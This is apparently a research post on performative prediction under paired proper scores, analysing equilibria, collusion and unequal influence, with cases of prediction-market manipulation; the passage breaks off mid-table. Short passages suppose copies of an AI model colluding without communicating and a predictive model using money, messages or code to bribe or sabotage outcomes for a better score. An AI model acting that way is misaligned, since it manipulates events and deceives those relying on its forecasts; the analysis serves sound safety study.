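Averaging the predictions would not be enough without subtracting the scores. If two predictors on LINEAR each received their own Brier score, both reporting 0 and both reporting 1 would be equilibria. However, Oesterheld and colleagues find that in a simple model of a prediction market, where the outcome responds to a weighted average of the traders' predictions, the market's prediction is close to a fixed point if every trader's weight is small. With 32 equally weighted predictors on LINEAR, each given its own Brier score, the shared equilibrium report is about 0.390, while the paired score gives exactly 0.4 with only two predictors.

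No straight-line reaction can break this arrangement. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so f(m) can rise by at most 1 as m goes from 0 to 1, which limits a straight line's slope to at most 1. The slope equals 1 only if f(m) = m everywhere, so that the outcome's probability always equals the published mean. All paired scores are then zero, and the predictors have no incentive to make any particular report, or even to agree with each other.

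Under the logarithmic score, a predictor can gain by moving away from the fixed point even when the response is a straight line. LINEAR itself is safe, but a line with the same slope of 0.75 and its fixed point at 0.01 is not. If the rival stays at 0.01 and predictor 1 reports 0.5, the mean is 0.255 and the true probability is about 0.19. That is below the midpoint of the two reports but above the logarithmic break-even point of about 0.15, so predictor 1 gains about 0.21. The break-even point is this low because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes the rival for calling the event nearly impossible when it is merely unlikely.

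### TIPPING: one calm equilibrium, by luck

Under the Brier score, a continuous reaction can threaten a shared fixed point only if the reaction has several fixed points. TIPPING has three, at 0.1, 0.58 and 0.9.

When both predictors report 0.1, predictor 1 gains from a higher report only if it raises the mean past the tipping point at 0.58, where f rises above the diagonal. Even a report of 1 raises the mean only to 0.55. The true probability is then 0.5, still below the mean, and predictor 1 loses 0.09. So predictor 1 does best to stay at 0.1, though the margin is small. A report of 0.7 set off the run when depositors heard only predictor 1, but now it raises the mean only to 0.4, where depositors are still calm, and predictor 1 loses 0.36.

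Now start with both predictors at 0.9. If predictor 1 moves to 0, the mean falls to 0.45 and the true probability to about 0.233. Predictor 1's report is then off by 0.233 and its rival's by 0.667, so predictor 1 gains 0.39 and the fixed point at 0.9 is not an equilibrium. The fixed point at 0.58, where the reaction slope is 8/3, is not an equilibrium either. If predictor 1 moves from there to 0.1, the mean falls to 0.34 and the true probability to 0.1, so its report is exactly right and it gains 0.23.

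With two predictors, then, 0.1 is the only equilibrium, and the bank probably survives. This is because of where the tipping point lies, not because survival is the good outcome. From either 0.1 or 0.9, one predictor can move the mean by up to 0.45 towards the other end. The tipping point is 0.48 away from 0.1, just out of reach, but only 0.32 away from 0.9. If depositors panicked a little sooner, so that the steep stretch ran from 0.3 to 0.6, the tipping point would be at 0.42 and 0.9 would be the only equilibrium instead. With the steep stretch from 0.35 to 0.65, neither is an equilibrium, since a predictor can gain 0.15 by jumping to the opposite extreme. No pair of definite reports is then an equilibrium, so the predictors could reach one only by choosing their reports at random.

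### What more predictors protect

If one of n predictors moves away from p*, the mean m moves only 1/n as far. The other reports stay at p*, so the predictor again gains only if the true probability moves more than halfway to the new report. That halfway point is p* + (n/2)(m − p*), so a small move gains only if the true probability responds to the mean with a slope greater than n/2. In a group the size of the Philadelphia panel, the true probability would have to move by more than 16 percentage points for each point of change in the published mean before a lone forecaster could gain from a small departure.

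The table shows the most that a single predictor can gain by leaving each fixed point of TIPPING while the others stay.

| Predictors | Limit on the slope | Leaving 0.1 | Leaving 0.58 | Leaving 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no gain | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.5 | no gain | 0.23 | no gain |
| 4 | 2 | no gain | 0.11 | no gain |
| 5 | 2.5 | no gain | 0.02 | no gain |
| 6 | 3 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

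Adding a third predictor makes 0.9 an equilibrium. A predictor who moves from 0.9 to 0 now lowers the mean only to 0.6, where the true probability is about 0.633, and loses 0.33. With six predictors, even the tipping point, 0.58, is an equilibrium. One predictor can move the mean only between about 0.483 and 0.65. That range lies within the steep stretch, where the slope of 8/3 is below the limit of 3. A predictor who moves from 0.58 to 0 loses about 0.04.

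Adding predictors therefore helps keep predictions self-consistent, but it does so at every fixed point, including the one where the bank probably fails. The paired score gives predictors no reason to prefer one fixed point over another, because everyone scores zero at any fixed point they share. If each of six predictors expects the other five to report 0.9, its best choice is to report 0.9 too, and the run is likely because they all expected each other to predict it.

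Having more than two predictors also makes each one's best report on LINEAR depend on what the others report, which it doesn't do at all with two. If two of three predictors are stuck at 0.5, for example, the third does best by reporting 0.45. All three reporting 0.4 is still an equilibrium.

### Groups that move together

The limit of n/2 assumes that predictors move one at a time. If k of them move together and share their winnings, the limit falls to n/(2k). Two of six predictors can therefore profit by leaving 0.58 together. Three of six can profit by leaving 0.9 together, since they have the same combined effect on the mean as one predictor out of two.

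Even in LINEAR, where the slope is 0.75, the honest report fails once more than two thirds of the predictors collude. Suppose three of four predictors change their reports from 0.4 to 1. The mean becomes 0.85 and the true probability 0.7375, which is above 0.7, the midpoint between the two reports. Each colluder gains 0.015, and the honest predictor loses 0.045. Copies of one AI model might coordinate this way without communicating, if each expects the others to reason as it does.

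In Hudson's setting, where a decision maker chooses among actions, group size and collusion have the opposite effect. Under one of the rules Hudson studies, the decision maker averages the forecasts for each action and takes the action with the best average. With two predictors and a mild condition on the decision maker's preferences, every equilibrium leads to the best action. With three or more, this can fail because a single predictor may be unable to move the average far enough to correct the others.

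For example, suppose that action A succeeds with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.5, and that four predictors all report 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The decision maker picks B, so the false reports about A are never scored. If one predictor changes its reports to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages become 0.25 and 0.375, and the decision maker still picks B. The same small influence on the average that prevents manipulation in the other setting prevents a single predictor from correcting the error here. But if three of them report A honestly, its average rises to 0.6, the decision maker picks A, and the three predictors' scores rise while the fourth's falls. Hudson proves that the good result holds again for groups of any size if an equilibrium must also withstand joint moves like this one.

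### Publishing a median instead

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses something close to a paired score. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the Peer score is the paired version of the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. The Community Prediction that Metaculus publishes is a median, not a mean, and also takes account of how long forecasts have stood. On many tournament questions, Metaculus hides it at first so that forecasters cannot copy it.

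Suppose the outcome responds to the weighted median prediction instead of the average. If all the other predictors report the same fixed point and nobody has half the weight, a single predictor cannot move the median by deviating. It can only worsen its own expected score. Every fixed point is therefore an equilibrium under any strictly proper score, with as few as three predictors and however steeply the outcome reacts.

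When forecasters disagree, however, the middle forecaster has most of the influence. If three equally weighted reports are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, any change the middle forecaster makes between 0.3 and 0.7 changes the published number by the same amount, while the other two cannot change it unless they cross 0.5.

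## When one prediction is drawn at random and published

Suppose a newspaper asks two predictors how likely a bank is to fail, then tosses a coin to decide which one's answer to print. The predictors report before the toss, and neither sees the other's report. Once the bank has failed or survived, both receive a paired score, whichever answer was printed. Depositors react only to the printed report, so the true probability of failure is f(p1) if predictor 1's report appears and f(p2) if predictor 2's does.

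Each predictor has an exposure of one half, just as it would if the newspaper printed the average of the two reports. But when a predictor changes its report, averaging always moves the printed number by half the change, while a coin toss moves it by the full change half of the time and not at all otherwise. If the public has a tipping point, the full change can therefore push it past that point when half the change would not.

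As with averages, the results below come from algebra on the paired score, except for one theorem of Hudson's. They assume the Brier score unless another is named.

### Replacing two true probabilities with their average

For a fixed report, the expected score is linear in the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues write it, for any proper score, as G(p) + g(p)(q − p), where g(p) is the slope of G at the reported probability. For the Brier score this is the familiar −p² + 2pq − q, in which q appears only to the first power. Both predictors have committed to their reports before the toss, so each can work out its expected score from the average of the two possible true probabilities, (f(p1) + f(p2))/2. The factorised formula then becomes

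expected paired score of predictor 1 = (p1 − p2)(f(p1) + f(p2) − p1 − p2)

In TIPPING, suppose predictor 1 gives 0.7 and its rival gives 0.1. If the newspaper prints 0.7, depositors panic, the true probability is 0.9, and predictor 1's expected paired score is 0.64 − 0.04 = +0.60. If it prints 0.1, depositors stay calm, the true probability is 0.1, and predictor 1's expected paired score is 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. The average is +0.12, which matches the formula's 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1 − 0.7 − 0.1).

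### When a shared fixed point survives

Let both predictors start at a fixed point p*, and let predictor 1 move to p'. Since f(p*) = p*, the rival's terms cancel and the formula reduces to

gain from leaving p* for p' = (p' − p*)(f(p') − p')

The gain is positive only if publishing the new report p' moves the true probability from p* to a value f(p') that is past p'. This follows from the halfway condition, which requires the average true probability to move more than halfway from p* to p'. Half of the time the newspaper prints the rival's report and the true probability stays at p*, so the average gets more than halfway only if f(p') is past p'.

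Under the coin toss, p* is an equilibrium only if the graph of f is never below the diagonal to the left of p* and never above it to the right, over the whole range from 0 to 1. Averaging imposes the same requirement, but only on the means that one predictor can reach alone, from p*/2 to (1 + p*)/2. Any fixed point that is an equilibrium under the coin toss is therefore also one under averaging, but the reverse isn't always true.

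The incentive is smaller under the coin toss, though. A predictor that can bring about the same printed number under both arrangements gains only a quarter as much under the toss, because the two reports are half as far apart and the newspaper prints the new number only half the time.

A continuous reaction function with a single fixed point passes the stricter test for the same reason as under averaging. If the function's graph crosses the diagonal more than once, no shared fixed point passes, whereas under averaging a second crossing caused a failure only if one predictor could move the mean past it.

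### How LINEAR and TIPPING fare

In LINEAR, publishing one prediction at random gives the same expected paired scores as publishing the average, whichever proper score the newspaper uses. This holds for any straight line, because the average of f(p1) and f(p2) equals f at the average report. Under the Brier score, the best report is therefore still 0.4.

On TIPPING, averaging left the calm fixed point at 0.1 as the only equilibrium, and drawing one prediction at random removes that one too. A predictor that moves from 0.1 to 0.7, the lowest report that causes a full panic, gains 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. From 0.9, the best move is to 0.4, the highest report that leaves depositors completely calm, and it gains 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The middle fixed point, 0.58, isn't an equilibrium either, since a predictor gains about 0.058 by moving to 0.34.

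If the predictors take turns giving the best reply to each other's latest report, they go round in a circle:

| Rival's report | Best reply | Expected paired score of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the only equilibrium, each predictor independently tosses a coin to decide whether to report 0.3 or 0.7. Against such a rival, both of these reports have an expected score of zero, and every other report does worse. For example, reporting 0.1 gains 0.04 when the rival reports 0.3 and loses 0.12 when the rival reports 0.7, for an average of −0.04.

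In this equilibrium the published prediction is always wrong by 0.2. When the newspaper prints 0.3, the true probability is 0.1, and when it prints 0.7, the true probability is 0.9. Overall, the bank fails half of the time. A lone predictor on TIPPING, paid by the ordinary Brier score, would have announced 0.1 or 0.9 and been exactly right. So here the paired score makes the published prediction less accurate than it would have been with no rival at all. (A reader who knew the predictors' strategy could correct the printed number, but depositors who did so would no longer react as TIPPING assumes.)

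The sharp corners of TIPPING aren't to blame. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate bank runs with a smooth reaction function,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and stays close to the diagonal between them. With two predictors and a printed average, 0.1 is an equilibrium, because no single predictor can raise the mean above 0.55. Under the coin toss, a predictor can leave 0.1 for 0.78. If the newspaper prints that number, the true probability becomes about 0.802, a slight overshoot, and the predictor gains about 0.015. The best move away from 0.9 gains about 0.033, and 0.6 fails in both directions.

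Adding predictors helps, as it did with averaging. If the newspaper picks one of n reports with equal probability, a predictor gains by moving from p* to p' only if f(p') is more than n/2 times as far from p* as p' is. On TIPPING, three predictors are enough to ensure that none gains by leaving 0.1, four are enough for 0.9, and six for 0.58. Under averaging, the numbers were two, three and six.

### Hudson's theorem and the exception for even odds

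Hudson proves a general theorem about random publication. For any paired score built on a strictly proper score, any number of predictors and any fixed point other than even odds, there is a continuous reaction function for which that fixed point is not an equilibrium. For events with more than two possible outcomes, the exception is the forecast that gives them all the same probability. The theorem holds whether the draw takes place before or after the predictors report, as long as nobody tells them the result of the draw.

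A short construction proves the claim. Let all n predictors report p*, choose any other probability r, and let p' be the point one nth of the way from p* to r. Then draw a continuous f with f(p*) = p* and f(p') = r. If one predictor switches to p', the newspaper prints its report one time in n, so the average true probability is

p* + (r − p*)/n = p'

Only the predictor that moved now reports exactly the average true probability, so a strictly proper scoring rule gives it a higher expected score than the others.

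The argument does not depend on p* differing from one half, so even odds are no safer than any other fixed point. A direct Brier calculation with two predictors confirms this. Suppose f is 0 up to 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at 0.6 and stays there, so that f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(0.6) = 1. If predictor 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.6 while its rival stays at 0.5, the true probability averages 0.75 over the random draw. Predictor 1's report is off by 0.15 and its rival's by 0.25, so predictor 1 gains 0.0625 − 0.0225 = 0.04.

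A prediction of one half is special for a single predictor. The results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that, under a score that treats yes and no alike, a single predictor at a fixed point of one half has no incentive to change its prediction slightly. Under the paired score, this holds at every shared fixed point, not just at one half.

A single predictor can also score better by reporting a probability far from a fixed point of 0.5. If the slope is 0.75, reporting 1 instead of 0.5 raises the true probability to 0.875 and the expected score from −0.25 to −0.125. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any fixed point, there is a reaction with a slope below 1 under which another report has a higher expected score, and this example shows that 0.5 is no exception.

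Hudson's theorem is a milder warning than theirs in one respect. Under the Brier score, when a coin toss decides which of two predictions is published, a reaction that gentle can't give either predictor a reason to leave a fixed point they share, because the outcome never overshoots a new report. The reaction has to be steep somewhere or jump. But bank runs are a standard example of performative prediction because depositors may react that steeply, so the theorem matters beyond contrived functions.

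The problem comes from combining a random draw with predictions that directly influence the event. Hudson proves that when predictions affect the event only through the decision maker's action, the decision maker can safely choose at random which predictor to believe. The problem also does not arise if the newspaper announces in advance whose prediction it will publish and lets the other predictor read that prediction before giving its own.

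### The logarithmic score and the pull towards even odds

The choice of score matters in practice because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, large language models are usually trained to minimize the negative of the logarithmic score. The effect of this choice is easiest to see when every prediction fulfils itself exactly, so that f(p) = p. Under the Brier score, no predictor can then gain or lose by changing its prediction, because the probability of the outcome always equals the published prediction.

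Now pay the predictors by the logarithmic score, and let both start at 0.2. Predictor 1 moves to 0.4. The true probability is 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the toss, and the average is 0.3. Its expected gain, using natural logarithms, is

0.3 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.0066

Splitting the move from 0.2 to 0.4 at 0.3 shows where this comes from. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 brings the report to the average true probability and raises the expected score by about 0.0282. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 overshoots that average by the same distance and lowers the expected score by about 0.0216. These changes would cancel under the Brier score, which gives accuracy the same weight everywhere. The logarithmic score gives accuracy more weight near 0 and 1, so the part of the move nearer to 0 counts for more.

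The same reasoning applies at every other fixed point except 0.5. A predictor gains by moving its report towards 0.5, and the gain can be large when the event is rare. For example, a predictor that moves from 0.01 to 0.5 gains about 0.49. A predictor already at 0.5 loses by moving in either direction. The only equilibrium is therefore for both predictors to report 0.5, which makes the event as unpredictable as it can be. A lone predictor rewarded by the logarithmic score would instead predict an outcome with certainty, and that outcome would occur.

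This is the pattern in Hudson's theorem, where every fixed point except even odds is vulnerable, but it depends on both the score and the reaction function. The spherical score, which is also proper, gives a predictor the probability it assigned to what happened, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). It weights accuracy most near one half, so it rewards moving away from one half instead of toward it. With f(p) = p, a predictor that moves from 0.5 to 0.7 gains about 0.0019, and the only shared reports that aren't vulnerable are 0 and 1. Among smooth, strictly proper scores for yes-or-no events, only the Brier score and its rescaled versions weight accuracy equally at all probabilities, so only they favor neither direction.

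Because f(p) = p is a straight line, the same gains would arise if the newspaper printed the average report, so these pulls don't come from the random draw itself. Gains can also arise when predictions don't fulfil themselves perfectly. With a fixed point at 0.2 and a slope of 0.95, moving from 0.2 to 0.4 under the logarithmic score still gains about 0.0017. At a slope of 0.9, the same move loses about 0.0032 because the true probability falls too far short of the new report.

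## When one prediction influences the outcome more than the other

With two predictors, both the published average and the coin toss gave each of them half of the influence. Suppose instead that depositors trust one of the two more than the other. Let w be predictor 1's exposure, so that the true probability is f(m), where m is now a weighted average:

m = w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2

At w = 1/2 this is the plain average, and at w = 1 the public sees only predictor 1's report. Both predictors still report at the same time and know w and f. The results below again come from algebra on the paired score under the Brier score. For a straight-line reaction, they also hold if a newspaper prints predictor 1's report with probability w and predictor 2's otherwise.

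### How steep the reaction can be

Let both predictors start at a fixed point p*, and let predictor 1 change its report by d. The weighted average moves by w × d, and the true probability moves by slope × w × d. By the halfway condition, predictor 1 gains only if the true probability moves by more than d/2, which means that

slope > 1/(2w)

This limit is 1 at equal exposure, 2/3 when w = 3/4, and 1/2 when the public sees only predictor 1's report. If a curved reaction stays below the limit everywhere, a predictor cannot gain by moving its report, however large the move. A self-defeating reaction is safe at any w, because it moves the true probability away from the new report.

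The rival has a share of 1 − w, so its limit is 1/(2(1 − w)), which rises as predictor 1's falls. At w = 3/4, the slope would have to exceed 2 to tempt the rival. Unequal influence therefore makes the more influential predictor easier to tempt and the other harder.

LINEAR has a slope of 0.75, so its fixed point at 0.4 is no longer an equilibrium once w exceeds 2/3. The table shows what happens when predictor 1 moves from 0.4 to 0 while predictor 2 stays at 0.4.

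| Predictor 1's share w | True probability after the move | Predictor 1's divergence | Rival's divergence | Predictor 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | −0.04 |
| 3/4 | 0.175 | 0.0306 | 0.0506 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | +0.08 |

In every row, predictor 1 becomes less accurate than it was at 0.4, where its divergence was zero. It gains in the last two rows only because it makes the other predictor even less accurate.

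### Why nothing offsets the gain

At w = 1, the move to 0 makes the event easier to predict, which raises each predictor's expected Brier score by 0.15. This increase cancels in the paired score, as designed. But the move also brings the true probability close to predictor 1's new report and away from the rival's, which raises predictor 1's score and lowers the rival's. Subtracting one score from the other adds these two effects together.

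The rival could defend itself only by pulling the outcome back towards its own report, and for that it needs influence. At equal exposure, the rival's unchanged report holds the average halfway between the two, so on LINEAR the outcome never gets far enough to make the move pay. At w = 1 the rival's report has no effect on the outcome. It can't adjust to the new prediction either, because it has already answered. (Letting it answer second is a different arrangement, with a different result.)

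A tipping point makes the problem worse. On TIPPING, the calm fixed point at 0.1 was an equilibrium under equal averaging because a single predictor could not quite push depositors into a panic. It is no longer an equilibrium when predictor 1's share exceeds about 52 per cent. At a share of 55 per cent, predictor 1 can report 1, which raises the weighted average to 0.595 and the true probability to 0.62, and gain about 0.13.

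### One published predictor and one hidden one

If the honest report is no longer an equilibrium on LINEAR, we can look for what replaces it at w = 1, where the game has a short solution because the true probability is 0.1 + 0.75 × p1.

Start with the published predictor. For any fixed report by its rival, its expected paired score contains the term +0.5 × p1², so the graph of its score curves upwards and the best report is always at one end, 0 or 1. Reporting 0 makes the true probability 0.1, and reporting 1 makes it 0.85. The two expected paired scores are

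report 0: (p2 − 0.1)² − 0.01

report 1: (0.85 − p2)² − 0.0225

The published predictor can't settle on always announcing 0 or always announcing 1. If it always announced 0, the hidden predictor would report 0.1 and outscore it by 0.01. The published predictor would then do better to announce 1, because the hidden predictor's report of 0.1 would be wrong by 0.75 and the published predictor would outscore it by 0.54. If the published predictor always announced 1, the hidden one would report 0.85, and the published one would then score better by switching back to 0.

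So the published predictor has to randomise, which it will do only if both extremes give it the same score. Setting the two expressions equal gives p2 = 0.4667, where each extreme scores about 0.124.

The hidden predictor can't affect the outcome or its rival's score, so it faces an ordinary proper score, and its best report is the average true probability. That average must therefore equal its equilibrium report, 0.4667. If the published predictor announces 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.1 + 0.75y, so y is about 0.489. In this equilibrium, the published predictor outscores the hidden one by about 0.124 on average. There is no other equilibrium, because only one report by the hidden predictor keeps the gap that small.

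The published prediction is either 0 or 1, with nearly equal probability, and the event's true probability shifts between 0.1 and 0.85 in response. A lone predictor on LINEAR would at least announce 0 every time. Only the hidden prediction is honest, but publishing it instead would give the hidden predictor the same incentive to misreport.

The published predictor's average Brier score is about −0.124, compared with −0.249 for the hidden one and −0.24 for two honest predictors at the fixed point. Anyone comparing past scores would therefore miss the problem and conclude that the published predictor was a much better forecaster.

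### An abrupt change at two thirds

The same method solves LINEAR for any share above 2/3:

| Predictor 1's share w | Predictor 1 reports | Rival reports | Predictor 1's average paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 (57%) or 1 (43%) | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 0 (54%) or 1 (46%) | 0.433 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0 (51%) or 1 (49%) | 0.467 | 0.124 |

The reports move away from 0.4 abruptly as exposure becomes less equal. At a share of 66 per cent, both predictors report 0.4, and the event's probability is also 0.4. At 67 per cent, predictor 1 reports only 0 or 1, and the probability swings between about 0.2 and 0.7. Once moving away from 0.4 improves a predictor's score at all, the gain grows with the square of the distance, so the predictor moves as far as it can.

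Just past the limit, however, predictor 1 gains only about 0.001 from this. A predictor that calculates its best report exactly would still take that gain, but one that learns from noisy scores might never detect it. The gain is much larger at w = 1, which would give a learning process a stronger signal.

### How exposure becomes unequal

A forecaster who is better known or has a larger audience has more exposure, even if a newspaper prints both forecasters' numbers side by side. Timing can also give one prediction more exposure, even if neither predictor sees the other's answer. If two analysts submit their reports on Monday and the newspaper prints one on Tuesday and the other on Friday, depositors may have emptied the bank before the second report appears.

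In a betting market, exposure can depend on money. Early studies of prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, relied largely on platforms that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that the usual assumption that each trader is too small to move the price may no longer hold. It models a rich, biased trader among others who partly follow the market price. Other traders may not fully undo a manipulator's effect on the price. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), manipulation can affect the price in both the short and long run, and the price returns more slowly as it nears its old value.

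Some schemes deliberately create unequal exposure. Luo and colleagues' wagering scheme gives the most weight to the language models that predict the highest scores for themselves, which is sensible when forecasts can't affect the event. But if people act on the combined forecast, the model with the most weight also has the most influence on the outcome.

The paired score can also reward a predictor for seeking attention. On LINEAR, a predictor with three quarters of the influence earns about 0.031 per event in equilibrium, and one with all of it earns four times as much. The first predictor would therefore pay for advertising, or leak its report to a larger newspaper, to gain more influence. Its influence would also give it a good track record, which could then attract still more readers.

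### Influence by means other than the prediction

So far, predictors have been able to affect the event only through their reports. A reader of Hudson's work raised a case in which everyone expects Bob to win the presidency, so one predictor bribes him to drop out and bets on Alice. Hudson agreed that predictors with other ways of influencing the world can use them to become more accurate than their opponents, but replied that a predictive model can, by default, only predict.

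Much depends on that default. Suppose both predictors would honestly have given Bob a probability of 0.8. After the bribe, predictor 1 reports 0 and its rival, unaware of the bribe, reports 0.8. Bob does not win, and predictor 1 gains 0.64. In general, a predictor that secretly shifts the true probability and reports the new value gains the square of the shift. This gain doesn't depend on the reaction slope, so predictor 1 benefits from the bribe even if nobody reads the predictions. Unlike on LINEAR, predictor 1 doesn't have to misreport. Its prediction is perfectly accurate, so nothing in the score reveals the bribe.

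Hudson's reply is a fair defence of the theory, which concerns how predictions are rewarded. Hudson links the work to Oracle AI, the proposal to restrict highly capable AI systems to making predictions, but the defence covers only systems under that restriction. A model that can also send messages, spend money or run code has other ways to affect the event, and the paired score gives it a reason to use them.

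In the simplest case, the rival's own efforts could cancel the bribe. Suppose that, after seeing both reports, each predictor can freely shift the true probability by up to 0.1. The one with the higher report pushes it up and the other pushes it down, so it stays where it was. Neither gains by misreporting when their power is equal, for much the same reason as when their exposure was equal. If predictor 1 can shift the probability by 0.1 and its rival by only 0.04, a shift of 0.06 remains, and predictor 1 can gain 0.0036 by misreporting.

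Even between equals, influences on the outcome may not cancel. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model employees who bet on whether a project will finish on time and who can also help or hinder it. Optimists bet on success and help, while pessimists bet on failure and hinder, each at some cost. When two equally cautious traders hold different beliefs, their efforts cancel exactly only if the market price is one half.

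A given effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, which changes the probability most when it is near one half. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 but raises 0.1 only to about 0.14. The trader whose belief is closer to one half gains more from each unit of effort, and so works harder. When the price is below one half, that trader is the optimist, so the net effect is to help the project. Both traders also spend effort that partly undoes the other's, which Ottaviani and Sørensen count as waste. Their traders have opposing stakes from the start because they already disagree, whereas two predictors who agree under the paired score have none until one departs from the shared prediction.

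*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who each vote on the outcome they are betting on. The general formula gives Alice's vote a weight of α and Bob's a weight of 1 − α, much like w, but the paper analyses only equal weights. The longer version, *Trading On A Rigged Game*, proves that once Alice has raised the price, she does strictly better by voting for a high outcome, whatever Bob does. The same reasoning applies to the paired score, where the predictor with the higher report always gains from a higher true probability.

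Equal power does not keep these traders honest, because a market maker funds their winnings. If Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice picks the side she thinks Bob's private information favours. Under a quadratic score, she moves the price from 0.5 to 0.75 for the high outcome or to 0.25 for the low one. Bob then moves it to 1 or 0, and both vote for that side, even if Bob's information favours the other. They split a profit of 0.25, whereas two predictors under the paired score cannot make a joint profit.

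### Bets whose outcome someone can move

Betting markets offer real cases of lopsided influence, although their traders receive bet payouts rather than paired scores. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an October 2025 earnings call by reading out a list of words such as "Bitcoin" and "staking". Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people had bet $84,000 on which words speakers would use on the call. A single speaker could therefore settle the bets on a word by saying it.

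A suspected case in Paris involved tampering with the instrument that measured the outcome. The betting platform Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the city's temperature using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Euronews (2026), the reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April, while other sources showed different figures, and a bettor who had backed an unusually high temperature made almost €30,000. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint about tampering. Rumours that someone used a hair dryer were unverified at the time.

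The most detailed evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), which studied Polymarket contracts that paid out if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes. After these contracts launched, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds before each contract closed, and prices partly reversed within the next ten seconds. News about Bitcoin would not normally cause such a reversal.

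Dai and colleagues then looked at the 10 per cent of five-minute periods with the most unusual last-second trading. In those periods, a side with at least a 90 per cent chance at market prices just before the close lost 34 per cent of the time if the late trading ran against it, compared with 1 per cent in normal periods. They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspect periods and broke even in the rest. They were chosen because of their profits, so the $8.2 million is weaker evidence of intent than the trading pattern is.

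### Equalising the weights

If unequal exposure causes the problem, the direct remedy is to make it equal. The shares don't have to match exactly. On LINEAR any share up to two thirds is safe, but with a slope of 0.95 the limit is about 53 per cent. Whoever sets the weights therefore needs some idea of how strongly people react, and needs more precision when they react strongly.

Publishing only the average helps if the public can't learn the individual reports elsewhere. Anonymity also helps, because readers then can't give a famous forecaster's report more weight. A coin toss can equalise exposure if neither predictor knows the result when it reports, though steep reactions still cause the problem described earlier. None of these measures stops a well-known predictor from announcing its own prediction publicly.

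Polymarket tried something similar with the Bitcoin contracts. In August 2026 it began settling them on an average price instead of the price at a single instant, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues found that the unusual trading largely disappeared and that the remaining pushes against the favoured side won no more often than in normal periods. They also found no sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute.

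The accounts that the same method picked out in the 79 days before the change had made $7.4 million in the suspect periods. In an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because the method selects accounts that have just done well, but chance alone is unlikely to explain both such a large decline and the change in trading. The comparison with the paired score is still only loose. Moving the price of Bitcoin costs money, so weakening each push can make pushing unprofitable, whereas a predictor who makes a false report loses only accuracy.

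Changing the payments is less promising than changing the weights. Paying the exposed predictor half as much halves both its gains and its losses, so its best report stays the same. Subtracting only half the rival's score would reduce the reward for making the rival wrong, but it would also leave half the predictability term in place. For the move from 0.4 to 0 on LINEAR at w = 1, predictor 1 gains 0.08 with full subtraction, 0.11 with half, and 0.14 with none.

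Equalising the weights on the reports does nothing to prevent bribes or sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study payment rules that never reward participants for actions that harm whoever commissioned the forecasts. In the worst case, with n participants, these rules cost on the order of n times as much as a rule without this protection. The paired score can't provide the protection when reports differ. Its payments sum to zero, so if a better outcome raises one predictor's expected payment, it must lower another's, which gives that other predictor a reason to prevent the better outcome.

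### Adding predictors

A larger group helps only if it reduces the largest share of the influence. The halfway condition is the same for any number of rivals at p*, so the limit on the slope is still 1/(2w).

Suppose predictor 1 has three times as much influence as each of the others. With one rival, its share is 3/4, and on LINEAR it gains by moving its report from 0.4 to 0. Adding a second rival with its own audience reduces that share to 3/5, and the same move now loses 0.016. The honest report is an equilibrium again.

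If the public still reads only predictor 1, adding rivals doesn't change the predictions or predictor 1's score. With a hundred hidden predictors on LINEAR, the hidden ones all report 0.467, and predictor 1 still announces 0 about 51 per cent of the time and 1 about 49 per cent. Predictor 1 still earns 0.124, but each hidden predictor now loses only about 0.001.

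## When the rival sees the published prediction before answering

When the public saw only predictor 1's report, predictor 1 could gain by making its rival wrong, because the rival had already answered. If the rival instead answers after reading predictor 1's report in the newspaper, predictor 1 no longer gains by manipulating the outcome. The public still sees only predictor 1's report, because the organisers keep the rival's answer secret until the bank has failed or survived.

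### Why the order of answers matters

By the time the rival answers, the public has already reacted to p1, so the true probability is f(p1). The rival cannot change that probability or predictor 1's score. It therefore faces an ordinary proper score, and its best answer is f(p1). Its divergence is then zero, which leaves only predictor 1's own:

expected paired score of predictor 1 = −(p1 − f(p1))²

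This is never positive and is zero only when p1 is a fixed point. The table shows what the change of timing does on LINEAR.

| Predictor 1's report | True probability | Predictor 1's score if the rival answers 0.4 without looking | Predictor 1's score if the rival reads the report first |
|---|---|---|---|
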